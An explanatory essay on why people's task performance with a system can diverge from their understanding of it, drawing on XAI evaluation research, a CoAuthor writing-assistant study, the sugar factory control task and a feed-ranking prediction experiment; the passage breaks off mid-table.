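# Why task performance and understanding of an AI system can diverge, and how studies can measure both

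## What it means to understand a system, and why studies measure performance instead

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to build AI systems whose workings people can follow. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) defines an explainable system as one that describes the reasoning behind its decisions and predictions. Researchers who build such a system need to show that its explanations help people understand it better. Often their evidence is that people who saw the explanations did better at some task. But people can do well at a task with a system and still be wrong about how it works.

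In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed people a feed of political posts ranked by a hidden algorithm, then gave them pairs of new posts and asked which one the algorithm would place higher. One woman chose the post with fewer words and was right 87% of the time. The algorithm took a post's likes, subtracted twenty times its retweets and divided the result by its views, without using length. Presumably the shorter posts in this collection tended to do well on that formula. Her description of the algorithm was wrong, even though her score suggests that she understood it.

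### Functional and structural understanding

The woman's word-count rule was part of her mental model. A mental model is a person's internal representation of a system, used to explain it, predict it and decide how to act on it. People build these models through use. Prior knowledge and expectations also shape them, according to Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) says that a good mental model lets a user simulate the system mentally and know its limits. It does not have to resemble the machinery. Popowski and colleagues point out that people can work a fridge's controls without knowing the thermodynamics of refrigeration.

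Understanding a system can be functional or structural. Functional understanding is knowing what the system will do with a given input. Structural understanding is knowing which parts, inputs and rules produce that behaviour. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), for example, adapted a writing assistant called CoAuthor for an experiment in *From Use to Oversight*. Writers press the Tab key to get up to five ways of continuing the text, and use a separate Instruction Box to make requests about tone or content. Someone who knows this much can use the tool and has a functional understanding of it.

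Structural understanding goes further and covers how CoAuthor works internally. When the writer presses Tab, CoAuthor sends the recent text to a large language model, a program that produces likely continuations of text, and the model returns 15 candidates. CoAuthor drops duplicates and blocked content, then shows five of the remaining candidates at random. It places anything in the Instruction Box in front of the writer's text and sends both to the same model. Rismani and colleagues tested both kinds of knowledge with short quiz items, such as whether suggestions appear automatically when the writer stops typing (they do not) and whether the Instruction Box feeds a different language model from the text editor (it does not). A person could write with CoAuthor for months without needing to know which model the box feeds.

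Ordinary chatbot users show a similar split. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025. About 86% could identify what a chatbot does, which is to write and answer questions in text. But 45% thought it answers by "looking up the exact answer in a database", and only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct and 44% choosing the database. The question is crude, since many chatbots now also search the web, but regular use does not seem to have taught people much about how chatbots work.

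The gap often does the user no harm, but Sanchez and colleagues give an example where it would. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list the files that their version-control software should leave out of the shared record, and passwords are often stored in files on that list. A user who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read those files may send secrets to an outside company. The agent could still write excellent code, so a study that scored only the code would miss the problem.

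Papers differ in how they use these words. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses "functional understanding" to mean knowing what a system is for, and "mechanistic understanding" to mean knowing how it works. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", knowing that something is so.

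Some of the disagreement is about what understanding is, not just what to call it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a definition under which a person understands a thing if they have at least one of a set of relevant abilities. By that standard, the woman with the word-count rule arguably did understand her algorithm, since she could predict it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) takes the stricter view that being able to replicate a process does not necessarily imply understanding what underlies it. A good enough score therefore counts as understanding under the first view, but only as evidence of it under the second.

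### From explanation to performance

Studies measure performance partly for practical reasons. To examine a person's mental model, a researcher needs an elicitation method, a procedure that gets the person to express the model in a form others can study, such as a diagram or an interview. Elicitation takes time to run and longer to analyse, whereas a task score is already a number. Researchers also have no settled procedure for elicitation. Sanchez (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies and found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of mental models.

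Studies also measure performance because one theory makes it look like a fair substitute for understanding. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out this theory as a causal chain. Initial instruction gives the user a first mental model of the task and the AI. Explanations that are good and that satisfy the user then improve that model, which leads to better performance and to appropriate trust, meaning that the user relies on the AI where this is warranted and not otherwise.

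Hoffman and colleagues draw from this chain what they call a primary hypothesis for XAI, which is that a measure of performance is also a measure of how good the user's mental model is. They warn against taking this for granted and propose testing it by comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers with each other and with an expert's.

The warning is justified because the chain runs in only one direction: it predicts that a good mental model will produce good performance. To infer a good model from a good score, a researcher must also assume that little else produces good scores. That assumption failed in the ranking experiment, where about 8% of the 1,250 participants scored 80% or higher with an account that matched the real rule weakly or not at all. Only 11% of participants gave an account that matched it well, so a high score alone was poor evidence of how well a participant's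 account matched the rule.

People can understand a system better and still perform worse with it. Rismani and colleagues had 48 people write a cover letter with CoAuthor after watching one of two videos. One video explained only how to use the tool, and the other also explained how it worked. Two of every five suggestions from the tool contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake. People who saw the longer video knew more about the internals, as intended, but their letters contained more errors per word (a moderate difference of 0.67 standard deviations). Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the tool may have trusted and relied on it too much.

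This result calls for caution. The group with the usage-only video included more native English speakers (67% against 42%), although a follow-up analysis found no sign that this explained the extra errors the better-informed group accepted. Human raters saw no difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone. And in an earlier pilot with eight people, the better-informed writers had accepted proportionally half as many flawed suggestions. Still, the chain implies that people who understood more would accept fewer errors, and Rismani and colleagues predicted the same before they ran the study.

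Hoffman and colleagues recommend that studies use more than one method of eliciting mental models, because results on one task may not match results on another. They say elicitation can be limited to a representative group of 10 to 12 participants.

They support the call for several methods with two older findings. In one study, better diagrams did not go with better predictions, and in another, people could run a simulated factory well while understanding it poorly. They give no calculation or citation for the number 10 to 12. They add that if the quality of the elicited mental models lines up with performance, later studies might use performance as a surrogate measure, one that is easier to collect than the measure of interest. Under this advice, researchers can use performance scores this way only after checking them against mental models, and that check depends on those 10 to 12 people.

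The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), keeps both recommendations. It repeats the passage on 10 to 12 participants word for word, including the condition about surrogates, and still gives no justification for the number. But it revises the surrounding theory. It now describes the causal chain as "an early conceptual model" that is useful for showing where to measure but deficient as psychology. It treats the primary hypothesis as an assumption "made in some XAI work" that researchers should investigate.

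In the 2023 journal version, Hoffman and colleagues also question some researchers' assumption that a user who can predict what the AI will do must have a good mental model of it. They allow that this may hold under the original chain, but say it raises the question of whether anyone needs the AI at all, and they ask for proper validation of every such measure. So after five years, they had grown more doubtful of the hypothesis but had not changed the procedure for testing it.

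### Four things a study can score

The word "performance" covers several different measurements, which causes some of the confusion. The CoAuthor experiment helps separate them, although it did not include a prediction task.

| What the study scores | What the score records | Example with CoAuthor |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | What the person's own decisions achieve, with the AI's part removed or held constant | The share of accepted suggestions that contain a planted mistake |
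| User and AI together | The quality of what the two produce jointly | Errors per word in the finished letter |
| Prediction of the AI | Whether the person can state what the AI will do in given cases | Saying which suggestions an opening sentence will bring |
| The user's account | What the person can state about how the AI works | Answers to the quiz items about filtering and the Instruction Box |

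The joint score is usually the one an employer cares about, but it is the weakest measure of the user's understanding. A better language model improves the letters even if the writer has learned nothing. Scoring the user alone removes that problem, but the score still depends on more than knowledge. Every participant in the CoAuthor experiment noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes. Those who let mistakes through knew this too, so attention or time pressure may explain their scores better than their mental models do. Even so, some studies infer the accuracy of a mental model from performance. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) describes earlier work by Bansal and colleagues that did this.

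Prediction is closer to understanding because the person has to make a claim about the AI itself, but the claims differ between studies. Popowski and colleagues asked people what the algorithm would do. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more for closer estimates. Someone could learn that an AI gets nine in twelve questions right without being able to predict its answer to any of them.

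Popowski and colleagues argue that a mental model serves a particular task, so researchers should judge it by its usefulness for that task. On this view, being able to predict a system's behaviour can be enough. For someone who browses a feed for entertainment, a rough rule about popular posts may be all the understanding worth having. But they concede that other tasks require more, and that spotting a system's errors often requires knowledge of its internals. They give the example of a user who posts about past self-harm, hoping to reach others in recovery, and needs to know exactly what content the algorithm classifies as inappropriate.

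Of the four scores, only the user's account bears directly on structural understanding, and it takes the most work. Popowski and colleagues asked participants to describe the rule in their own words, and two researchers rated every description from 0 (no real match with the algorithm) to 3 (a complete match). Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking an explanation into separate statements and counting how many of an expert's statements the user also makes. Their expert's account of a car's cruise control contains six statements.

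Hoffman and colleagues list prediction both as a method for eliciting mental models and as a measure of user performance. If their test of the hypothesis used the same predictions as both the performance score and the evidence about mental models, the two would agree perfectly whether or not the hypothesis was true.

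## How people control a system they cannot describe

Hoffman and colleagues take one of their two warnings from a simulated sugar factory, which the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent introduced in 1984. Running the factory is a control task, in which a person changes inputs to bring a system to a target state. The participant hires workers to make sugar, and a single line of arithmetic connects the number of workers to the amount of sugar. People get better at running the factory with practice, but most cannot say how they do it. In some groups, the better managers knew less about the factory than the worse ones.

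### How the factory works

On each trial the participant chooses a workforce of 100 to 1,200 people, in steps of 100, and the computer shows how much sugar they made, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. With workers counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, both run from 1 to 12, and the rule is:

output = 2 × workers − previous output

The program raises any result below 1 to 1 and cuts any result above 12 to 12. On about two thirds of trials it also shifts the output one unit up or down at random. The factory starts at an output of 6, and the usual target is 9. Because of the random shifts, researchers count 8, 9 and 10 as hits. Fum and Stocco (2003) note in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning* that participants believe only 9 counts as a hit.

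The subtraction makes the task difficult because a high output on one trial lowers the next. Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, state the correct rule as hiring a number of workers halfway between the current output and the target. From 6, halfway to 9 is 7.5, so the manager should hire 7 or 8. Hiring 8 gives 16 − 6 = 10, which is a hit. From 12, which is too high, halfway is 10.5, so the manager has to hire 10 or 11, which is more than from 6. The natural reaction to an output of 12 is to cut the workforce, but cutting it to 7 gives 14 − 12 = 2.

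A much cruder rule is to hire 9 every time, on the grounds that 9 is the target. Without random shifts this rule would never score from a start of 6. The first trial gives 18 − 6 = 12, the next gives 18 − 12 = 6, and the factory swings between 12 and 6 forever. The shifts change that. Here are six trials with the same shifts for both rules, where the halfway rule rounds up when it falls between two numbers:

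| Trial | Random shift | Halfway rule: workers | Halfway rule: output | Always 9 workers: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 8 | 9 (hit) | 11 |
| 2 | +1 | 9 | 10 (hit) | 8 (hit) |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 (hit) | 10 (hit) |
| 4 | −1 | 10 | 9 (hit) | 7 |
| 5 | +1 | 9 | 10 (hit) | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 (hit) | 6 |

With 9 workers every time, the output jumps from one side of the target to the other on each trial, and the shifts change its distance from the target by at most one unit. So the output drifts towards the target of 9, may stay there for a while, and then drifts away again.

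The equation also limits how well anyone can do. If an upward shift, a downward shift and no shift are equally likely, a person who hires at random gets three or four hits in 30 trials, and one who follows the halfway rule perfectly gets about 25. The remaining misses are due to chance, because after an even output the best anyone can aim for is 8 or 10, and one time in three a shift carries the result out of range.

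### What practice, instruction and talking aloud did

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments with the factory and a companion task that uses the same equation. In the companion task, participants exchange remarks with a "computer person", choosing from a fixed list of attitudes, and try to make it very friendly and keep it that way.

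In their first experiment, which tested the effect of practice, participants hit the target more often in a second set of 30 trials than in the first, but their scores on a written questionnaire about the system were no higher after the second set than after the first. One question gave the current workforce (600), the current output (6,000 tons) and the next workforce (900), and participants had to pick the output that would follow (12,000 tons).

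The other two experiments tested the effects of instruction and talking aloud. Between two sets of trials, some participants received a detailed explanation that amounted to the equation in words. They then answered the questions better than people without it, but controlled the system no better. Talking aloud during the task (concurrent verbalisation) changed neither score on its own. Control improved only when participants received the explanation and also talked aloud.

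Practice improved control without raising question scores, and instruction raised question scores without improving control. Psychologists call this a dissociation, because two measures that should move together did not. The instruction result resembles that of the CoAuthor experiment, where people who had learned more about the tool's internals did not write better letters.

It is unclear why the explanation helped only those who talked. Perhaps talking made people apply the equation on each trial instead of merely knowing it. Talking alone may also help. *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance* (1989) reports a result consistent with the idea that talking helps people control a dynamic system, and finds that a graph of the system's behaviour helps too. When participants have both, one aid may hide the effect of the other, which could be why earlier studies found no effect.

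Berry and Broadbent learned very little when they asked participants to write down how they had reached the target. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit learning* that many left the question blank and protested that they were "unable to put it into words". Others wrote that they had increased and decreased the workforce to change the sugar level, which everyone who attempts the task does.

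The finding that attracted the most attention was that people who controlled the system better tended to answer slightly fewer questions correctly. Berry and Broadbent calculated ten correlations between control scores and question scores for different experimental conditions. These ranged from 0.21 to −0.80 and averaged −0.31. The evidence is weaker than the attention it received suggests. Nine of the ten correlations were negative, but only one of them, along with the average, was reliably below zero. A correlation of −0.31 also means that one score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

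### Two modes of learning

Broadbent and his colleagues explained these results by proposing that people learn in two ways. In Hayes and Broadbent's 1988 version, one mode is selective and effortful. The person picks out a few variables, tests ideas about them and can report the result. In the other mode, which is passive, the person picks up which events go together without choosing what to attend to, and cannot report what they have learned. Psychologists call the reportable kind explicit learning and the unreportable kind implicit learning.

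On this view, practice at the factory produces implicit learning and a questionnaire measures explicit learning, so task scores can rise while questionnaire scores stay flat. Explaining a negative correlation requires the further assumption that the two modes interfere with each other, so that the more a person learns implicitly, the less they learn explicitly.

The best evidence that people can control a system they cannot describe comes from a 1989 study by Stanley, Mathews and colleagues. Because questionnaires can miss what people know, participants wrote complete instructions for the task in their own words after every ten trials. The researchers then measured how useful the instructions were by how often other people hit the target when following them. Some of the original participants improved suddenly, but their instructions helped other people only if written about 40 trials after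 the improvement. So the participants seem to have used their knowledge long before they could explain it.

McGeorge and Burton, also in 1989, turned people's stated methods into computer programs and ran them. Only about a third of the participants had described a method that scored at least as well as they had. Squire and Frambach (1990) found that patients with amnesia ran the factory as well as other people in a first session but fell behind in a second. The researchers suggested that by then the others had begun to build explicit knowledge, which the patients could not do.

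In these findings, people could control the system before they could explain how, and this delay is probably real. The findings don't show that the two kinds of learning interfere with each other, and people might fail to explain what they do even if no separate learning system is involved. Stanley and colleagues suggested that people do the task largely by remembering particular past trials. A general idea, such as that being polite makes the computer person polite, is easier to put into words than a long list of remembered cases, so people may write it down even when they aren't using it.

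Hayes and Broadbent had tried to separate the two modes more directly, with two versions of the computer person. In the easy version, its attitude was the participant's latest entry minus two steps on the 12-step scale, plus a small random amount. In the hard version, its attitude depended on the entry from one trial earlier. People could describe the easy rule but not the hard one. After some training, Hayes and Broadbent changed the rule without warning, from two steps down to two steps up. People coped with the change better in the easy version when they had nothing else to do, but better in the hard version when they also had to produce random letters or digits.

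Two separate learning systems would be expected to produce this result. The extra job ties up conscious reasoning, which hurts the learning that depends on it and frees implicit learning from interference. If there were only one learning system, it would be hard to explain why the same distraction hurt one task and helped the other. Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed the field in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* and called this the only study that came close to showing a difference in kind between the two.

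But Green and Shanks (1993) repeated the experiment and did not get the reversal. They concluded that the two versions differ only in difficulty. They also suspected that Hayes and Broadbent had included people who had learned very little before the rule changed, and who therefore had little learning for the change to disrupt. David Shanks co-wrote both the failed replication and the sceptical review, so the two papers are not independent. Dienes and Berry, who are more sympathetic to implicit learning, nevertheless report the same failure, and add that Sanderson also found no reversal in 1990.

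### Good managers see less of the factory

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, explained the negative correlation without appealing to a conflict between modes of learning. They began by writing the factory out as a table of its 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces. If we ignore the random shifts, each of the 144 combinations leads to one next output, a step they call a state transition.

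Suppose that people learn mainly by remembering transitions they have seen. A good manager reaches the target early and stays close to it, and so keeps seeing the same few transitions: an output of 8, 9 or 10, a workforce of about 9, and another output near 9. A poor manager swings from 2 to 12 and back, and sees far more of the transitions in the table. Because the questionnaire covers transitions from all over the table, the poor manager has seen more of the answers and scores better.

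Buchner and colleagues expected this to hold only for people partway through learning. People who learn nothing do badly on both tests and people who work out the equation do well on both, so across these two groups the scores should rise and fall together. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because almost any overall correlation could come from some mixture of beginners, experts and people in between.

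In their first experiment, 38 students at the University of Bonn ran the factory for two blocks of 30 trials and then answered 12 questions about transitions. In the second block, each student saw between 13 and 28 different transitions. Those who saw more had fewer hits (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37), as Buchner and colleagues had predicted. In the first block, the number of transitions correlated only with question scores, and more weakly (0.28), presumably because nearly everyone still knew too little.

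The students' answers support the memory part of the argument more directly. They got 56% of the questions right when they had encountered the transition themselves, and 39% when they had not. But more than four fifths of the questions were about transitions they had never encountered, so memory for exact transitions cannot explain most of the correct answers. Buchner and colleagues suggest that people also reasoned from similar cases.

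The correlation that the argument was meant to explain, between hits in the second block and question scores, was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Buchner and colleagues suspected that a few very good and very poor learners were hiding it, so they used a statistical method to look for subgroups. The method split the students into a group of 28, in which the correlation was −0.73, and a group of 10, in which it was +0.61.

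These two numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the method had formed the groups from the same two scores. Removing the people who did well on both tests and the people who did badly on both leaves people who tend to be good at one and poor at the other, so a strong negative correlation among them is partly a product of the sorting. Buchner and colleagues put more weight on the number of transitions each person had met, which the method had not used. In the group of 28, this number correlated −0.67 with hits and 0.64 with question scores, and in the group of 10 it correlated with neither. This is better evidence, though not fully independent, because in a group selected this way, anything related to one score will tend to show the opposite relation to the other.

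In the second experiment, Buchner and colleagues tried to change how much of the table people saw. Eighty-one students did three blocks of 20 trials. About half kept the same target throughout, and the others got a new target in each block, which forced them to move around the table. They predicted that people with changing targets would see more transitions and therefore answer more questions.

They did see more different transitions, an average of 39.5 against 31.1, but they answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 against 9.7. Within this group, people who had seen more transitions did, if anything, slightly worse on the questions. In the group with a constant target, as before, seeing more transitions was correlated with fewer hits (−0.47) and better question scores (0.33). The correlation between hits and question scores was again negative but too small to distinguish from zero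 (−0.21).

Buchner and colleagues explain the surprising result by saying that people with changing targets saw many different transitions, each too few times to remember. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. It also implies that seeing more of a system helps only up to a point, and nobody has predicted where that point is.

The people with changing targets, though, had learned a simple rule about the smallest and largest workforces. They did worse on questions about transitions they had met (27% correct) than on questions about transitions they had not (38%). Three of the 24 questions involved hiring the minimum or maximum workforce, and these were easy because 1 worker always gives an output of 1 and 12 workers always give 12. Such questions made up 40% of this group's correct answers, against 29% in the other group. Buchner and colleagues accept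 that memory for transitions cannot be the only kind of learning.

Part of this explanation is still useful. Among people with a constant target, good control went with a narrower experience of the system in both experiments, and a narrower experience went with lower question scores. A weak negative correlation under those conditions can therefore be explained without two competing systems. But Buchner and colleagues say that their results concern only the negative correlations. They leave open why practice improves control and not question scores, and why instruction does the opposite.

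### Hitting the target without learning the system

The 38 students also described how they had approached the task, and five said it was important to keep the workforce at about 900. Buchner and colleagues tested this idea with 5,000 simulated managers, who each did 30 trials and chose the number of workers without responding to what the factory did. Managers who always hired 900 workers hit the target 10.34 times on average, while those who picked at random between 800, 900 and 1,000 averaged 9.76.

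The real students averaged 7.6 hits in their first 30 trials and 9.1 in their second 30. Even in the second set, the typical student did slightly worse than someone who set the workforce to 900 and never changed it. Other samples look similar. Dienes and Fahey's 20 participants averaged 8.2 hits in their first 40 trials (21%) and 13.0 in the next 40 (33%), while keeping the workforce at 900 succeeds on 34% of trials.

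Individual scores are harder to interpret than averages. Simulated managers who all used the constant rule scored anywhere from 0 to 29 hits through luck alone, with a standard deviation of 6.17. The best student in the second block had 19 hits, about 1.4 standard deviations above the constant rule's average. The comparison is rough because all the students got the same sequence of random shifts, while each simulated manager got a different one. A researcher who saw only that student's score would probably credit the student with some understanding of the factory, which the student might not have had.

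This shows that people can score in the usual range without knowing the equation, though it doesn't prove that most of them hire 900 workers and stop thinking. Improvement doesn't require knowing the equation either, as Fum and Stocco show with a computer model of a participant that never represents how workers affect sugar output. The model chooses among a few simple strategies: hire at random, repeat the last choice, repeat it only after a hit, hire about as many workers as the target number, or raise the workforce when output is too low and lower it when output is too high. It starts with no preference and gradually becomes more likely to use whichever strategy has worked.

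The model averaged 7.02 hits in the first phase and 8.83 in the second, compared with 7.26 and 9.26 for human participants, and Fum and Stocco did not tune it to fit. It also explains a result that is hard to account for if people just remember past trials. People find a target of 3,000 tons easier than one of 9,000, and those who practised on 9,000 before switching to 3,000 scored 12.84 after the switch, compared with 10.57 for people who began with 3,000. Their memories of how to reach 9,000 should have been nearly useless for the new target, but a habit such as repeating whatever worked last time would carry over.

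What people learn also doesn't seem to carry over to every task with the same equation, though knowledge of the equation should. Dienes and Berry report that Squire and Frambach found no benefit from moving between the sugar factory and computer person tasks, whose arithmetic is identical. In a 1988 study by Berry and Broadbent, practice carried over between two tasks about people and between two about transport, but not from people to transport or back. Telling participants that two similar tasks shared a rule made them do worse on the second one.

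### When the two scores come together

In the easy version of the computer person, where each reply depends on the participant's latest choice, people can both control the system and answer questions about it. Control scores and question scores diverge mostly in systems where the relevant cause is hard to notice, such as a choice with a delayed effect or the factory's previous output.

Long practice can also bring the scores together. In *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, Sanderson (1989) ran four experiments to find out when task performance and verbal knowledge are associated and when they dissociate, using a task in which people had to solve unknown equations by trial and error. Shanks and St. John report that Sanderson found that control improved and the accuracy of what people said improved weakly. The content of their answers changed much more than its accuracy.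 Sanderson's explanation is that people arrive with beliefs about how such a system should work, and may revise a wrong mental model several times before it becomes less wrong. During that period, they will seem to be learning nothing if their questionnaire answers are marked only right or wrong.

Task scores and question scores are also closer when the questions are more like the task. Berry and Broadbent gave people a workforce and asked them to predict the resulting output. A manager does the reverse, choosing a workforce given the output. Someone can know what to do at an output of 8 without knowing what would happen if they did something else.

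In later work, however, Berry asked people which workforce they would choose in various situations, and they did no better than chance. Marescaux, Luc and Karnas (1989) found out why by asking people, after 60 trials at the factory, what they would do next in particular situations, some invented and some taken from each person's own trials. People did best when the situation came from their own trials and the target was the one they had practised on. When they saw a situation they had handled correctly before, they repeated their earlier answer 57% of the time.

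Dienes and Fahey got a similar result in 1995 and concluded that people build something like a look-up table, a list of situations with a response that worked in each. Their participants performed at chance in situations they had not met. But people who dealt with the easy version of the computer person could also handle new situations, so they had apparently learned something general.

So part of the original dissociation came from asking people about things they had never needed to know. Shanks and St. John's Information Criterion requires researchers to establish that a test of awareness covers the same information that improved people's performance before concluding that people are unaware of what they have learned. Buchner and colleagues likewise conclude about the factory that both measures must draw on the same knowledge before a gap between them can be evidence about how people learn.

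Shanks and St. John give an example of how easily a study can break this rule. In an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues (1987), people had to find a target in one of the four quarters of a screen. Its position on every seventh trial followed from its positions on four of the previous six. People got faster at the seventh trial, but none could report a complete sequence, and Lewicki and colleagues took this as evidence of unconscious learning. But when the target appeared in one particular quarter on the sixth trial, two of the quarters were each twice as likely as either of the other two to contain it on the seventh. Someone who noticed only this pattern could have got faster, and the study would still have counted them as unaware.

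Shanks and St. John add a second condition, that the test of awareness must be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Free description usually fails this condition because people have to recall everything without the cues that the task provides. By these standards, they find no convincing case of unconscious learning in the control tasks. Marescaux (1997) likewise concludes in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* that what people learn from the sugar factory task seems accessible to consciousness, and finds little evidence for the strong dissociation that earlier researchers had claimed.

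Dienes and Berry accept that well-matched questions can bring out the knowledge, but argue that it can still be implicit in a useful sense. A person may give the right answer while believing it is a guess, and so not know that they have the knowledge. Many participants do say that they guessed or relied on intuition. But when Dienes and Berry wrote, nobody had tested this in the control tasks by asking people how confident they were in each decision.

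Dienes and Fahey trained 20 people on the factory task, then showed them each of the 12 possible outputs twice, once to choose a workforce for it and once to say whether they remembered seeing it during training. People chose well for 26% of the outputs they had met and 7% of those they had not, so they had learned something about particular situations. But they were no more likely to choose well for outputs they recognised than for ones they did not. If they had been consciously recalling earlier trials, they should have done better on the outputs they recognised. The test was small, but Dienes and Fahey found the same result when they reanalysed their 1995 data.

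The claim that two modes of learning work against each other has not held up well. It rested on weak correlations and on an experiment that others could not reproduce. There is better evidence that people learn much of the task as separate cases or habits, and can act on these before they can explain them. Researchers still disagree about whether to call such knowledge unconscious, but neither side thinks that people quickly learn the equation by practicing at the factory. In the terms used earlier, people gain some functional understanding of the region around the target, but little structural understanding.

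Which explanation is right matters for studying how well users understand an AI system. If users have knowledge that they can't express, interviews and diagrams will underestimate what they know, however good the questions. If their knowledge is limited to the cases they have met, better questions will reveal it, but only if the researcher knows what those cases were. With a system like the sugar factory, Hoffman and colleagues' comparison of the best and worst performers might rate the worst higher on understanding, because their mistakes had shown them more of the system. A log of the cases each person met would let the researcher check for this.

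## How an incorrect model can give correct predictions

A manager who always hires 900 workers can score about as well at the sugar factory as people who are trying to learn it. Similarly, a wrong rule predicts well when the feature it uses varies together with the feature the system uses, at least in the cases the person sees. For example, posts with many likes usually have many retweets too. If a feed puts the most-liked posts first, a user who thinks it ranks by retweets will usually predict the order correctly and see little evidence against their belief.

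Popowski and colleagues collected both a prediction score and a description of the rule from each of the 1,250 participants in their ranking experiment, which gives an idea of how often people with an incorrect model make correct predictions.

### What the ranking experiment did

Popowski and colleagues built 25 ranking algorithms and assigned about 50 people to each. Some algorithms used a number shown on every post, such as likes or the time of posting. Some used a feature that few readers would notice, such as the count of first-person pronouns. Others combined several features in odd ways or included random errors. A few used a large language model to score each post, for example on how well written it was.

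Each person first studied a feed of 12 political posts, six that the algorithm ranked high and six that it ranked low, and could add more. They then practised on ten pairs of new posts, choosing which one the algorithm would place higher and learning after each choice whether they were right. The test was another 30 pairs without feedback, and people rated their confidence on a few of them. Every pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so that the contrast was strong. After the test, people wrote the descriptions that the researchers rated from 0 to 3.

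The experiment tested a theory that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions. The idea behind it must come to mind easily (available), the idea must form a single concept (compact), and the algorithm must apply that concept much as the person would (aligned). Five of the algorithms met all three: most likes, most recent, most toxic, most factual in presentation and best written. People predicted these five correctly 85% of the time and the other twenty 54% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the hardest of the five averaged 79.6%, higher than the 61.6% average on the easiest of the others.

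The gap is probably clearer than it would be with real feeds, because Popowski and colleagues classified the algorithms themselves and, after an earlier version of the study, replaced three that were harder to classify. Still, the result shows that a program's complexity isn't what makes it hard to predict, since people did well with the language model's ratings of writing quality and badly with a simple count of first-person pronouns.

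### Good models predict well, and so do some bad ones

People who described the algorithm more accurately also made more accurate predictions. Average prediction accuracy was 97.5% for those whose description matched the algorithm completely, 90% for those with a strong match, and 55% for those whose description was entirely wrong. People who had found the rule could nearly always apply it, and most wrong rules were not much better than guessing. This supports using prediction accuracy to measure understanding, at least for comparing groups.

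It works less well for individuals. About 100 participants (8%) scored 80% or more even though their descriptions had a weak or non-existent match with the algorithm. Luck can't explain their scores, because someone who guesses on 30 pairs has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of getting at least 24 right, and 1,250 people guessing would produce about one such score. Only 133 people in the whole experiment gave a description with a strong or complete match. Even if all of them scored 80% or more, at least two in five high scorers described the algorithm poorly, though some of their descriptions were partly right, since a weak match also counts as poor here.

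The explanation lies in how often different rules pick the same post. Popowski and colleagues calculated this for their own test material, and these are some of the pairings with the highest agreement:

| What the algorithm used | What a person might think it used | Pairs on which the two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | Retweets, replies or views | 100% |
| Writing quality | Lack of toxicity | 85% |
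| Ratio of likes, retweets and views | Retweets | 82% |
| Ratio of likes, retweets and views | Right-wing content | 79% |
| Factual presentation | Lack of toxicity | 77% |
| Time of posting | Right-wing content | 72% |

In the likes condition, people commonly said, wrongly, that retweets, replies or views played a part, but they still scored well. The test could not have detected this error. In a less obvious case, people predicted the writing quality algorithm well, but unusually few described it completely, compared with the other four predictable algorithms. Some may have gone by tone, which would have given the right answer on 85% of pairs.

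Other correlations arose by chance in the particular set of posts. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns got near-perfect scores with a rule that placed posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old. That rule would be unlikely to work on a different set of posts, since every post is 15 days old at some point.

Practice with feedback leads people to drop rules that fail, but it can reinforce a rule that works for the wrong reason as much as a correct one. One woman who relied on word count scored 87% and said that "more often than not I was always proven right". Popowski and colleagues note that people regularly kept using incorrect models that were accurate only about 70% of the time.

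When practice went badly, more than 50 people said they added features to their rule. One person started with the time of posting, got a few answers wrong, and ended up with time, replies, retweets and likes. People rarely said how the features combined. A model like this is hard to disprove, because some combination of the features would probably fit whatever the feed did, but it is also hard to use for prediction.

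A correlation can only help people who notice it. In the ratio condition, someone who predicted from retweets could have scored about 82%, but the average score was no higher than about 60%. People mostly tried the features they expected a feed to use. Among those whose algorithm didn't use engagement (likes, retweets, replies and views), 44% thought it did.

### How well a wrong rule should score

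Suppose that someone in the ratio condition believes the feed favours right-wing posts. Their rule agrees with the algorithm on 79% of pairs. Suppose also that they apply it correctly 95% of the time, and occasionally misjudge a post or press the wrong button. There are two ways for them to be right. They can apply the rule correctly on a pair where it agrees with the algorithm, or slip on a pair where it doesn't, since with only two answers a slip away from the wrong one lands on the right one. If slips are equally likely on all pairs, their expected accuracy is

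0.79 × 0.95 + 0.21 × 0.05 = 0.761

or about 76%. A person who knew the real rule and slipped equally often would get 95%. Those averages are far apart, but a study sees one score from each person, and it may have only a few questions. The table gives the chance that each kind of person reaches 80%:

| Person | Expected accuracy | At least 8 out of 10 | At least 24 out of 30 |
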